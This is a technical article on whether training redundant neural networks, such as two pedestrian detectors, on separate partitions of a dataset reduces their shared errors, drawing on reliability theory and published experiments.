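# Training redundant neural networks on separate parts of a dataset: how much it reduces shared errors

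## Why redundant networks are trained on separate data

Engineers train redundant neural networks on separate parts of a dataset to make it less likely that all the networks in a safety-critical system fail together. Redundancy means having more than one component do the same job. An airliner, for example, carries several flight computers so that it can keep flying if one breaks. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, now do safety-critical jobs such as detecting people in the path of a car, and engineers duplicate them for the same reason. A duplicate is useful only if it works when the original fails. Identical networks give identical answers, so engineers have to make them differ. One easy way is to split the training data into parts that share no examples and train each network on a different part.

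### Two pedestrian detectors

A car with a forward camera and automatic emergency braking might use two neural networks that each check every image for a person in the way. The car brakes if either network detects one. Each network is a *channel*, one of several components that do the same task in parallel so that one can compensate for another's failure. If channel 1 misses a pedestrian but channel 2 detects her, the car still brakes. It fails to brake only if both channels miss her. An input on which all channels are wrong is called a *joint failure*.

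Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated …*, use the same example and expect this kind of committee to raise more false alarms as it grows, since any one member can trigger an alarm. Requiring two or more networks to agree reduces false alarms but misses more pedestrians. No voting rule can correct the error when every network misses the same pedestrian.

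How often two redundant networks fail together depends a good deal on which networks are paired. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several object detectors on images from a driving simulator. YOLOv8n, a small general-purpose detector, got about 19 percent of the objects in an average image wrong, counting phantom objects as well as missed ones. When they paired it with YOLOv5n, a model from the same family, both were wrong on about 16 percent. When they paired it instead with FCOS, a detector of a different design, both were wrong on about 8 percent. FCOS alone also scored better than YOLOv8n, so its different design may not explain the whole gap.

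Two channels can miss the same person by coincidence. For example, channel 1 might be weak on cyclists and channel 2 on people in falling snow, so both could miss someone cycling through snow. Two channels can also fail because of a single shared cause, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. The vocabulary of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard for electronic systems in cars, distinguishes this from a cascading failure, in which the failure of one part causes another to fail. Cascading failures should be rare between two detectors that don't use each other's output.

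ISO uses the term common mode failure when the parts also fail in the same manner. One of its examples is a system that compares the readings of two temperature sensors and treats a gap of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors are wrong by a similar amount, the gap stays small and the system misses the fault. Comparing two detectors likewise misses the error if both wrongly report an empty road. Rausand and Lundteigen write in their reliability lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that common-cause failures can defeat the purpose of redundancy. The nuclear industry has published guidance on modelling them since 1975.

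### How often both channels fail

Let p be the probability that a channel misses a pedestrian, assumed equal for both channels to simplify the algebra. Suppose first that the channels fail independently, so a miss by one doesn't change the probability that the other misses. Then both miss the pedestrian with probability p².

For channels that are not independent, Gottschalk and colleagues describe each failure with an indicator, a number that is 1 when the channel is wrong and 0 when it is right. The *failure correlation*, ρ, is the Pearson correlation between the two indicators, which means their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. With zeros and ones this is easy to work out. Each indicator has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the product of the standard deviations is also p(1 − p). The two indicators multiplied together give 1 only when both channels are wrong,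 so the mean of that product is the joint failure rate, and the covariance is the joint failure rate minus p². Therefore

ρ = (joint failure rate − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

and, rearranged,

joint failure rate = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p².

The approximation holds because 1 − p is close to 1 in any system worth installing. At a correlation of 0 the channels fail independently, and at a correlation of 1 they fail on exactly the same inputs, so the second channel adds nothing.

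Now let each detector miss one pedestrian in a thousand, a round figure chosen for illustration.

| Failure correlation ρ | Joint failures per million pedestrians | Improvement over one channel | Chance that channel 2 also misses, once channel 1 has missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000-fold | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91-fold | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | about 500 | 2-fold | 50% |

A correlation of 0.01, which most fields would consider negligible, makes joint failures eleven times as frequent here as they would be under independence, because ρp is ten times p². The two terms are equal when ρ is about as large as p, so for these detectors a correlation of 0.001 is enough to double the joint failure rate. Safer channels have a smaller p, so an even smaller correlation would double theirs.

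Making each detector more accurate does not remove this limit. As long as ρp is the larger term, adding the second channel reduces misses by a factor of roughly 1/ρ, however small p becomes. If each detector missed one pedestrian in a million, adding a second, independent detector would reduce misses by a further factor of a million, but with a correlation of 0.01 the reduction would be only about a factor of 100. Gottschalk and colleagues also get a factor of 100, but write that correlations as low as 0.01 are "rarely found in nature". The correlations they measured between small image classifiers were at least ten times as high.

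Correlated failures limit the benefit of adding channels. In their calculation for three channels, with all correlations at 0.01, the third channel brings the total gain to about 1,000. It contributes a factor of ten, whereas an independent third channel with p = 0.001 would contribute a factor of a thousand. In the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use for hardware, adding copies cannot reduce the rate of joint failure below a fixed limit, because the model assumes that some fraction β of a component's failures affect every copy at once. If ten components each fail one time in a hundred and β = 0.01, all ten fail together about once in 10,000 trials. Without the common cause, they would all fail together once in 10²⁰ trials.

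### Why shared training data is a suspect

Software engineers addressed a version of this problem with N-version programming, which Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, trace to the 1970s. Several teams separately write programs to the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The finished programs then run in parallel and vote.

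A neural network learns from data much of what a programmer would otherwise have decided. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers fit the examples, so gaps and errors in the examples tend to carry over into the weights. If the training images contain hardly any wheelchair users, or the people who labelled them skipped pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars, two networks trained on those images are both likely to handle these cases poorly. Giving the networks different starting weights, or adding a layer to one of them, will not supply the missing examples. The dataset would then be the single root cause in the sense of the standard.

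Some evidence for the suspicion comes from outside perception. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested the "component-sharing hypothesis" that if several decision-makers build their systems from the same training data or the same models, the same people will tend to get the bad outcome from all of them. On algorithmic fairness benchmarks, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how the developers adapted it. However, these systems made decisions about individuals, not detections in camera images.

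Comparisons of language models are weaker evidence because they do not isolate the effect of training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three companies' models correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, and it lists overlapping training data first among several possible causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, especially when they share a developer or an architecture. It also found more agreement among more accurate models. If the same held for pedestrian detectors, engineers who lowered p by building better networks would also raise ρ and lose part of the gain.

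Some pedestrians may be hard for almost any system to detect, so shared training data is not the only possible cause of shared errors. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, tested the emergency braking in a Honda, a Mazda and a Subaru. Automotive Dive reported that clothing with reflective strips, which makes people easier for drivers to see at night, hindered the braking systems of some of the cars. Dividing the same training images differently among the networks may not remove errors caused by this kind of input.

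### What makes a partition attractive

Redundant networks may make the same errors because they share training data, so the obvious remedy is to train them on separate data. A *partition* does this in the narrowest sense, by dividing one dataset into parts that have no example in common and training each channel on one part.

Splitting an existing dataset is attractive mainly because it requires no new data. Collecting a second set of driving images requires vehicles, drivers and, above all, labels. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost of labelling one image at between 0.775 and 22.50 euros, depending on the level of detail and the wage. At those rates, labelling a second set of a million images would cost between 775,000 euros and 22.5 million euros, whereas splitting the existing set takes a few lines of code.

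Training on separate data is also easy to document. The engineer keeps two lists of file names, and an assessor can confirm in seconds that no name appears on both. Few other arguments for the independence of two networks are so simple to check, which may be part of why the idea persists. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), which borrows from methods that keep a group of computers working when some of them give arbitrary wrong answers, warns that identical copies of a model could all fail in the same way. One remedy it proposes is training one architecture on different subsets of data. In support, it cites ensembles, which pool the outputs of several networks, as combining models that make independent errors, but whether the errors are independent is in doubt.

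Splitting the data equally between two channels also leaves each network with half the images, so it will probably be less accurate than a network trained on all of them. Suppose the split lowers the correlation ρ from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the error rate p from 0.001 to 0.00125 (invented figures again). The joint failure rate stays at about 500 per million, while each channel becomes less accurate. The split reduces joint failures only if it lowers ρ by a larger factor than it raises p.

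The practice is older than its use as a safety argument. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) with the proposal to train several networks, each on a different subset of the training data. Bagging and random forests later used random subsets too, but these normally overlap and so do not form a partition. The aim was mostly better accuracy, since pooling the members' answers cancels some of the errors if the members err on different examples. An encyclopedia article, *Ensemble learning*, mentions true partitions as a way to handle datasets too large for training a single classifier.

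### A partition is not a second source

A *source* is a separate act of data collection, such as another fleet of cars, another region, another hospital or another type of sensor. Training networks on two sources gives quite different guarantees from training them on two parts of a partition, although both give the networks different files and either can be called "separate data".

A fleet might film one city through one summer with one model of camera, and one firm might label all the footage. If an engineer then assigns each frame at random to channel 1 or channel 2, the split guarantees only that no frame is in both parts. At 30 frames per second, a car driving at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between frames, so the two channels may train on almost identical pictures of the same woman at a crossing. Both parts contain the same streets in the same light, and both lack snow. If the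 labelling firm habitually ignored people behind parked cars, both networks will learn to ignore them too.

A second source would be another fleet, recording in a northern city in winter, with different cameras and a different labelling firm. The two networks could still share gaps, since both fleets may have recorded few wheelchair users, but the weather, streets and labelling habits would differ. How much difference a second source makes depends on what the two collections have in common, which has to be checked case by case.

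An intermediate option is to assign each journey or district entirely to one channel, which keeps neighbouring frames together but leaves both channels with the same camera and labelling firm. If the dataset was pooled from several collections and each collection goes entirely to one channel, the two training sets also come from separate sources. Knowing only that two training sets share no examples is therefore not enough to infer how the dataset was divided or how often the two networks fail together.

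Comparing three values of ρ shows how much of the dependence between the two pedestrian detectors the partition removes and how much remains. Each value is for networks with the same amount of training data: one for networks that share their images, one for networks trained on separate parts of a single collection, and one for networks whose images come from different sources. The drop from the first value to the second is the reduction in dependence from partitioning the data. Any further drop to the third is the additional reduction the engineer misses by not collecting new data.

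## Theory: which part of the dependence a split can remove

The formulas for the three values of ρ come from a model that reliability researchers built in the 1980s to explain why programs written by separate teams fail on the same inputs. In that model, some inputs are harder than others, and this alone is enough to make failures coincide.

### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers all writing a program to the same specification. The *difficulty function* θ(x), which they called the intensity of coincident errors, is the proportion of those programs that give a wrong answer on input x. They then picked two programs from this population independently at random, which is about the best a project manager can hope for when two teams work without contact.

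On any given input, the two programs do fail independently, so both are wrong with probability θ(x)². But a system in use meets many different inputs, and the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all of them. Let E[ ] stand for that average, so that a single program has the error rate p = E[θ]. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

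joint failure rate = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be only p². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but tails on one is evidence that the condition favours tails. In the same way, a miss by one pedestrian detector is evidence that the pedestrian is hard to detect, which makes a miss by the other more likely.

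Varying difficulty makes voting less effective even when programs rarely fail. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, all programs are right on the same 98.98 percent of inputs, and only one program in ten is wrong on the hardest inputs. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varies, it takes seventeen programs to reach that level. On any input where θ(x) is above 0.5, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

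Experiments with real programs agree with the model. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write the same missile-defence program. They ran every version on a million test inputs and found far more joint failures than expected if the versions failed independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three.

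### Same data, separate parts, different sources

Networks have a difficulty function too, and it is much easier to estimate than for programs because training a hundred networks takes little effort. In *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, Partridge and Yates (1997) trained 132 networks to recognise distorted letters and measured each letter's difficulty by the number of networks that got it wrong. They used this to pick committees of nine that included networks good at the difficult letters. But their networks differed in several ways at once, and working out the effect of a split requires separating the influence of the training sample from everything else.

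Let q(x,S) be the probability that a network trained on the sample S is wrong on input x. Even for a fixed S, the result can vary because training normally starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. The difficulty θ(x) is the average of q(x,S) over all samples of a given size that the source could produce. Take two networks of the same design, each with its own random starting weights.

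Suppose that both networks train on the same sample S. On input x, both are wrong with probability q(x,S)². Averaged over the possible samples, this is θ(x)² plus the variance of q(x,S) from sample to sample, by the same rule about variances as before. Averaging over the inputs as well gives

same data: joint failure rate = E[θ²] + E[variance of q across samples].

The second part, the *sampling term*, measures how much the networks' errors depend on which examples were sampled. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, derived the same expression for two programs debugged with the same set of tests. Sharing the tests adds the variance across test sets to the joint failure rate, and drawing separate tests for each program avoids this increase. Popov and Littlewood suggest that the mathematics applies to "any kind of commonality" between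 versions.

If each network instead has its own independent sample from the source, S₁ and S₂, the probability that both are wrong on x is the average of q(x,S₁) times the average of q(x,S₂). Both averages equal θ(x), so

separate parts: joint failure rate = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

This is Eckhardt and Lee's result with samples in place of programmers. The split removes the sampling term but leaves Var(θ) unchanged.

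Littlewood and Miller (1989) supplied what is needed for different sources. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, they considered teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages, so that each method has its own difficulty function. For networks trained on data from sources A and B, the same reasoning gives

different sources: joint failure rate = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

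The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for networks from source A also tend to be hard for networks from source B. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for networks from one source tend to be easy for networks from the other, and the two networks then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

A cyclist in falling snow illustrates the difference between the terms. Suppose that half of all samples from a source contain a few such cyclists, and that a network detects this cyclist exactly when it was trained on one of those samples. Then θ = 0.5. Two networks trained on the same sample both miss the cyclist with probability 0.5, and two trained on independent samples both miss it with probability 0.25, so the split halves the joint failures. But if the fleet drove only in summer, so that no sample contains snow, and every network therefore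 misses the cyclist, then θ = 1 and both channels fail together however the engineer divides the images. A second source that includes winter driving could lower θ_B for this cyclist.

### A worked example

Let 1 percent of inputs be hard, with θ = 0.5, and let the remaining 99 percent be easy, with θ = 0.001. A single network then has the error rate

p = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006.

Two networks trained on independent samples fail together at the rate

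E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0025,

which is about 70 times p². Subtracting p² and dividing by p(1 − p) gives ρ ≈ 0.41. The two training sets have nothing in common except their source, yet once one network has failed, the other fails about 42 percent of the time. The second channel reduces failures by a factor of 2.4, where an independent one would have reduced them by a factor of 167.

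The table compares this with other ways of training the two networks, all with the same p. The row for shared data assumes the case most favourable to splitting, where whether a network gets a hard input right depends only on the sample. If the sample had no effect on this, sharing the data would produce no more joint failures than splitting it.

| Training data of the two networks | Joint failures per million inputs | ρ |
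| --- | --- | --- |
| Same sample | 5,001 | 0.83 |
| Separate parts of one source | 2,501 | 0.41 |
| Two sources that share half of their hard inputs | 1,256 | 0.20 |
| Two sources that share no hard inputs | 11 | −0.004 |
| Independent failures, for comparison | 36 | 0 |

Nearly all the joint failures come from the 1 percent of hard inputs. In this example, splitting the data can at best halve those failures, while a second source could remove almost all of them if its hard inputs were different.

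In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) consider a positive covariance more likely in practice than a negative one, and they saw no way to justify assuming a negative one in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data. They also found a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the review calls that case contrived.

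A weaker result holds without any assumption about the sign. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. The probability that both networks fail when one is trained on A and the other on B is therefore at most the average of the probabilities for a pair trained on separate samples from A and a pair trained on separate samples from B. The mixed pair can still do worse than the better of those two pairs. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, for programming methods, pairing a good method with a much less reliable one can be worse than using the good one twice. An engineer who has one large, well-labelled collection and one small, poor one faces the same risk.

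### Failure probabilities of individual images

The model relies on each input having its own probability of failure. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured such probabilities directly by training a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. He changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the other random choices in training. The networks classified 94.42 percent of the test images correctly on average, but they classified one image correctly in only 36.2 percent of the runs and another in 60.7 percent.

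All of these runs share one training set, so the measured failure rates, such as 63.8 percent for the first image, are values of q(x,S) for a single S, not values of θ(x). Training on another sample of photographs might have made that image easy or hard for nearly every network.

Jordan's figures can also be used to calculate how often two of his networks fail together. From each image's failure rate q, he computed that test accuracy should vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points if errors on different images are independent. The square of this standard deviation is the average of q(1 − q) divided by the 10,000 test images, so the average of q(1 − q) is about 0.021. Since q² = q − q(1 − q), subtracting 0.021 from the average error rate of 0.056 gives an average q² of about 0.035. Two networks trained on the same data are thus both wrong on about 3.5 percent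 of the images, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer. If the two networks failed independently of each other, this would be 0.3 percent. The correlation between their failures is about 0.6.

Some of that 0.6 comes from Var(θ) and some from the sampling term, and runs on one training set cannot separate the two. The remaining 0.4 reflects the random seed. In general, the total variance of the failure indicator, p(1 − p), is the sum of Var(θ), the sampling term and the average of q(1 − q). New random weights already give the engineer the benefit of the last term without giving up any data, so splitting the data can lower only the 0.6.

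### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for separate parts assumes that the parts are independent samples. Two random halves of a dataset meet this condition exactly if its examples were drawn independently from a source. Random halves of a driving-image dataset don't, because near-duplicates such as neighbouring video frames can end up in both. The joint failure rate is then E[θ²] plus the average covariance between q(x,S₁) and q(x,S₂), and some of the sampling term remains. If both halves contain frames from all the same journeys, most of it may remain.

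Both channels can also depend on something other than the training images, such as a pretrained network that the engineer fine-tunes on each part. Popov and Littlewood's argument suggests treating this as a shared sample with its own variance term.

The comparison also assumes equal amounts of data, whereas splitting a fixed dataset in two gives each network half. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) compared networks trained on each half of a set of 60,000 images with networks trained on the full set. For all three network designs, both networks trained on half the images were less accurate. The smallest gap was 99.56 percent correct against 99.58 percent, and the largest was 99.30 percent against 99.61 percent, which is nearly twice as many errors.

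The loss was larger on CIFAR-10. When Jordan removed 80 percent of the training images, as a five-way split would do for each channel, accuracy fell to about 87.5 percent and the error rate more than doubled. Two such networks would both be wrong on 1.6 percent of images even if they failed independently. To both be wrong less often than two networks trained on the full set (3.5 percent of images), they would need a failure correlation below about 0.18, compared with 0.6 for the full-data pair.

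An engineer with a fixed dataset is therefore choosing between E[θ²] for half-size samples and E[θ²] plus the sampling term for full-size ones. Popov and Littlewood considered the equivalent choice for debugging and concluded that if running tests takes little effort, engineers should merge two test sets and run both programs on all the tests. Sharing the tests makes the programs more alike, but the extra tests remove enough faults to outweigh that. By analogy, both networks should train on all the data. But the argument assumes that testing never introduces a new fault, whereas a network can start to get an input wrong after training on more examples, so the theory alone does not determine which option gives fewer joint failures.

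All of these rates are also averages over many possible pairs of networks, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Majority votes of three of Knight and Leveson's programs were about ten times as reliable as single programs on average, but Littlewood and colleagues note that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Even an engineer who knew θ(x) exactly would still need to test the two networks installed in the car together.

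### Why the sampling term should shrink as datasets grow

The sampling term corresponds roughly to the variance of a learning method, which Wood and colleagues describe as the variation in a model due to different training sets. Small samples from one source can differ a lot, but large ones contain nearly the same mix of examples, so networks trained on large samples should make nearly the same errors.

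This can happen quickly with rare kinds of pedestrian. Suppose that one image in 10,000 shows a person on crutches, and that a network detects such people if and only if its sample contains at least one. The probability that a sample of 10,000 images contains none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. Two networks trained on the same sample therefore both miss people on crutches with probability 0.37, while two trained on independent samples both miss them with probability 0.37², or about 0.14. With 100,000 images per sample, the probability that a sample contains none falls to about 1 in 22,000. Nearly every network then detects people on crutches, so using separate samples can prevent almost no joint failures.

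Kinds of pedestrian that are ten times rarer will now appear in some samples and not in others, as people on crutches did before. If the data matches the traffic, each of these kinds also appears on the road a tenth as often, so it adds less to the joint failure rate. The sampling term should therefore fall as the dataset grows, unless there are so many rarer kinds that together they are as common as the earlier ones. Only experiments can show how fast the errors of real networks converge in this way.

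More data from the same source does not reduce Var(θ) nearly as much, because the gaps in the collection remain and some pedestrians are still hard to see. For a large dataset, most of the dependence between two channels may therefore come from Var(θ), which splitting cannot reduce.

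## Experiments that count joint failures after a split

Whether a split helps depends on how large the sampling term is in real networks and how much accuracy each network loses by training on fewer examples. Few experiments address both. The most informative one used small networks and tiny images, so its results are only a rough guide to how a car's pedestrian detectors would perform.

### Eight ways to pair two networks

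Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of convolutional networks, which recognise images by passing small filters over them. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs and the letters from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. For each pair, they chose whether the two networks would share their training data, their architecture and their initializer, which is the rule for drawing the random starting weights. When the data was not shared, they partitioned the dataset and trained each network on one part. Each network had two convolutional layers and an output layer, except that when the architectures differed, one of the pair had a third convolutional layer. The researchers ran each of the eight resulting configurations ten times.

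Only separating the training data clearly reduced the correlation between the networks' failures. On EMNIST, the correlation was 0.71 in all four configurations with shared data, whether or not the networks also shared an architecture or initializer. With separate data it was 0.57 or 0.58. On CIFAR-10, separating the data lowered it from 0.73–0.74 to 0.65–0.66. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the networks failed independently in every configuration, including the one in which they had different training data, architectures and initializers.

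However, the networks trained on separate data were less accurate. The table applies the earlier formula, p² + ρp(1 − p), to the correlation ρ and error rate p for pairs that had the same architecture and initializer and differed only in their data.

| Dataset and training data | ρ | Error rate of one network | Joint failure rate | Chance that network 2 is also wrong, once network 1 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
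| EMNIST, shared | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 74% |
| EMNIST, separate | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, shared | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22.3% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, separate | 0.66 | 33.9% | 26.3% | 78% |

On EMNIST, splitting the data made the two networks' errors less correlated but more frequent. These effects cancelled almost exactly, so both networks were wrong on about as many images as before. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of lower correlation, and the share of images that both networks got wrong rose from about 22 to 26 percent. On both datasets, each network also made more mistakes of its own.

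### The unexplained gap in accuracy

These figures may be unreliable because the networks' error rates do not fit the reported training setup. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on only half of the training data, because networks with shared data would otherwise have had twice as much. Gottschalk and Rottmann repeat this in the published book chapter. If every network trained on the same number of randomly chosen images, all of them should have been about equally accurate, since a network's accuracy does not depend on which half its partner trains on. But the networks with separate data made 17 percent more errors on EMNIST and 22 percent more on CIFAR-10 than those with shared data, and these gaps are many times larger than the variation between runs.

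Neither version of the paper explains the gap. The pairs with shared data may in fact have trained on the full set, or something besides the training images may have differed. For example, the researchers also split the validation images and may have used them to decide when to stop training.

If the pairs with shared data did have the full set, the table shows the choice facing an engineer with a fixed dataset, and the split brought no benefit on EMNIST and did harm on CIFAR-10. If all networks had the same amount of data, it is fairer to compare pairs of equal accuracy. Keeping the error rates of the shared-data networks and changing only ρ lowers the joint failure rate from 6.5 to 5.4 percent on EMNIST and from 22.3 to 20.9 percent on CIFAR-10. So even on the reading most favourable to the split, it removes only about 16 percent of the joint failures on EMNIST and 6 percent on CIFAR-10.

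On that favourable reading, the correlations also give rough sizes for the terms in the theory. On EMNIST, random starting weights and other chance events in training account for 29 percent of the variance of the failure indicator (1 − 0.71), the choice of training sample for 13 percent (0.71 − 0.58), and differences in difficulty for the remaining 58 percent. On CIFAR-10 the shares are 27, 7 and 66 percent. The difficulty term, Var(θ), is the largest on both datasets, and splitting cannot reduce it.

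### Errors made with confidence

Gottschalk and colleagues also tested whether the correlation disappears among images of similar difficulty. In Eckhardt and Lee's model it should, because networks trained on independent samples fail independently on inputs with the same θ(x). They had no direct measure of θ, so they used the networks' uncertainty instead, measured as the entropy of the probabilities a network assigns to the classes. This entropy is low when one class gets nearly all of the probability and high when several classes share it. For each test image, they added the two networks' entropies, then sorted the images into eight equal bins, from the most confident to the least.

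The correlation persisted in every bin. For the lowest-confidence images, pairs with separate data, architectures and initializers had a correlation of 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR-10. For the higher-confidence half of the EMNIST images, it was 0.98 or higher, so if one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. Splitting the data helped mainly with images of intermediate confidence. It lowered the correlation from 0.71 to about 0.4 in the seventh of the eight EMNIST bins, but changed almost nothing in the first four.

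A safety monitor that flags uncertain outputs will not catch confident errors, and here a second network trained on separate data hardly ever caught them either.

Part of the pattern probably comes from the binning. If only one of the two networks is wrong, they disagree, so at least one is likely to have low confidence, which moves the image to a less confident bin. This leaves the confident bins mostly with images that both networks get right or both get wrong. Labelling mistakes could add to the effect. If somebody labelled a handwritten "l" as an "i", two good networks would both confidently answer "l" and be marked wrong.

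### Samples of equal size

The data-sharing experiment in *Picking on the Same Person* controls the amount of data more convincingly. In its "fixed" setting, k models all train on the same n examples. In its "disjoint" setting, the researchers draw kn examples and divide them at random among the models, so each model still gets n. As one would expect, the error rates in the two settings were nearly identical. This makes it seem even more likely that the gap in Gottschalk and colleagues' results came from a difference in the amount of data or in the training procedure.

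The examples were records about people, such as German credit contracts and answers to a US census survey. The researchers trained logistic regressions, support vector machines, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks, and averaged the results over 25 trials. They divided the rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent.

Models trained on the same sample generally failed together more often than those trained on disjoint samples. But for logistic regression on the census data, models trained on disjoint samples were at least as likely to fail together at some sample sizes. The researchers note that the results are sensitive to the small number of people whom every model fails, so the trends can be erratic. The two settings converged as the samples grew, as the theory predicts if the sampling term shrinks.

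The models in each group did different tasks, which limits the comparison with redundant channels. On the German data, one model predicted whether a loan was good or bad and the other whether the amount was above 2,000. A joint failure therefore meant that both models were wrong about the same person, but on different questions. A person whose creditworthiness is hard to judge may have a loan amount that is easy to guess, so shared difficulty probably linked these models less strongly than it would link two pedestrian detectors.

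Dividing the joint failure rate by the rate expected under independence works well when the error rates are equal, as they were here, but it can mislead when they are not. On EMNIST, the split hardly changed the number of images that both networks got wrong, but the ratio fell from 8.3 to 6.0, which makes the split look like a success. The ratio fell because the networks trained after the split were less accurate, so they would have had more joint failures even if their errors were independent.

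### The cost of smaller training sets

Splitting a fixed dataset leaves each network with less training data. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that even simple networks classify well, two networks trained on separate halves were together almost as accurate as one trained on the whole dataset. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* combined the two networks by adding their outputs. For the three network designs, the pairs classified 99.57, 99.50 and 99.57 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly, compared with 99.58, 99.51 and 99.61 percent for single networks trained on all 60,000 training images. The differences are one, one and four images.

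A better comparison for the pair trained on halves would be two networks that both trained on the full set. The researchers tested something close to this by pairing networks that each trained on the full set but used different numbers of bits for weights and activations. These pairs made 34 to 37 errors on the test set, whereas the pairs trained on halves made 43 to 50. This favours training both networks on all the data, although the difference in design may also have helped.

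The researchers did not report how often two networks trained on separate halves were wrong on the same image. For pairs trained on the full data, their other figures imply that both networks were wrong on the same 24 to 27 of the 10,000 images. Individual networks were wrong on 39 to 49, so the failure correlations were about 0.5 to 0.7. Without the same count for the halves, the experiment does not show whether splitting the data reduced joint failures.

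Bootstrapping is a milder way than splitting to give networks different data. Each network trains on a sample as large as the original dataset, drawn at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. On average, a sample contains about 63 percent of the distinct examples, compared with 50 percent for half of a dataset, and two samples normally overlap. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) warned that this loss of data can hurt neural networks and instead trained every member of an ensemble on the full dataset. Random starting weights and a random order of examples made the members different enough for good performance.

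The smaller number of distinct examples may not fully explain the weak results of bootstrapping. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran adjusted for it in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (2020) and still found no benefit over simpler ensembles. If their result carries over to partitions, training on separate data would add little to the variety that random seeds already provide, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Their experiments used small ensembles and problems with little noise, and they did not count joint failures.

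Later studies found similar drops in performance. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), ordinary bootstrapping gave prediction errors 3 to 38 percent larger than training every member on all the data, across all eight datasets. The paper attributes the increases to the smaller amount of data per member. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) reports that bootstrapping also lowered performance in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Each member learned from a random three quarters of the recorded experience, but smaller training batches or the diversity among members could also have lowered performance.

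Dwaracherla et al., in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, did find that bootstrapping helps when the amount of noise varies from input to input. They judged how well an ensemble estimates its uncertainty across several inputs, which is different from measuring how often its members fail together. Still, real driving data probably has uneven noise, since a labeller will make more mistakes with distant pedestrians at night than with nearby ones at noon.

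Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the effects of data and random seeds. They made many versions of a training set by randomly reweighting its examples, then trained many networks with different seeds on each version. Across several tasks, the seeds accounted for more of the uncertainty in the predictions than the changes to the data did. This agrees with the rough breakdown of the EMNIST results above, where the seeds accounted for 29 percent of the variance and the sample for 13 percent. But Jain and Bates measured variation in predictions, not errors, and their reweighting kept every example in the training set, so the networks' training data differed less than it would after a partition.

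### Missing examples and misleading examples

The earlier example of people on crutches, who appear in one image in 10,000, helps explain why splitting a dataset can fail to reduce joint failures. Training two networks on separate samples of 10,000 images, instead of one shared sample of that size, lowered the probability that both miss these people from 0.37 to 0.14. But an engineer who already has 20,000 images could instead train both networks on all of them. The probability that the full set contains nobody on crutches is 0.9999^20,000, which is also about 0.14.

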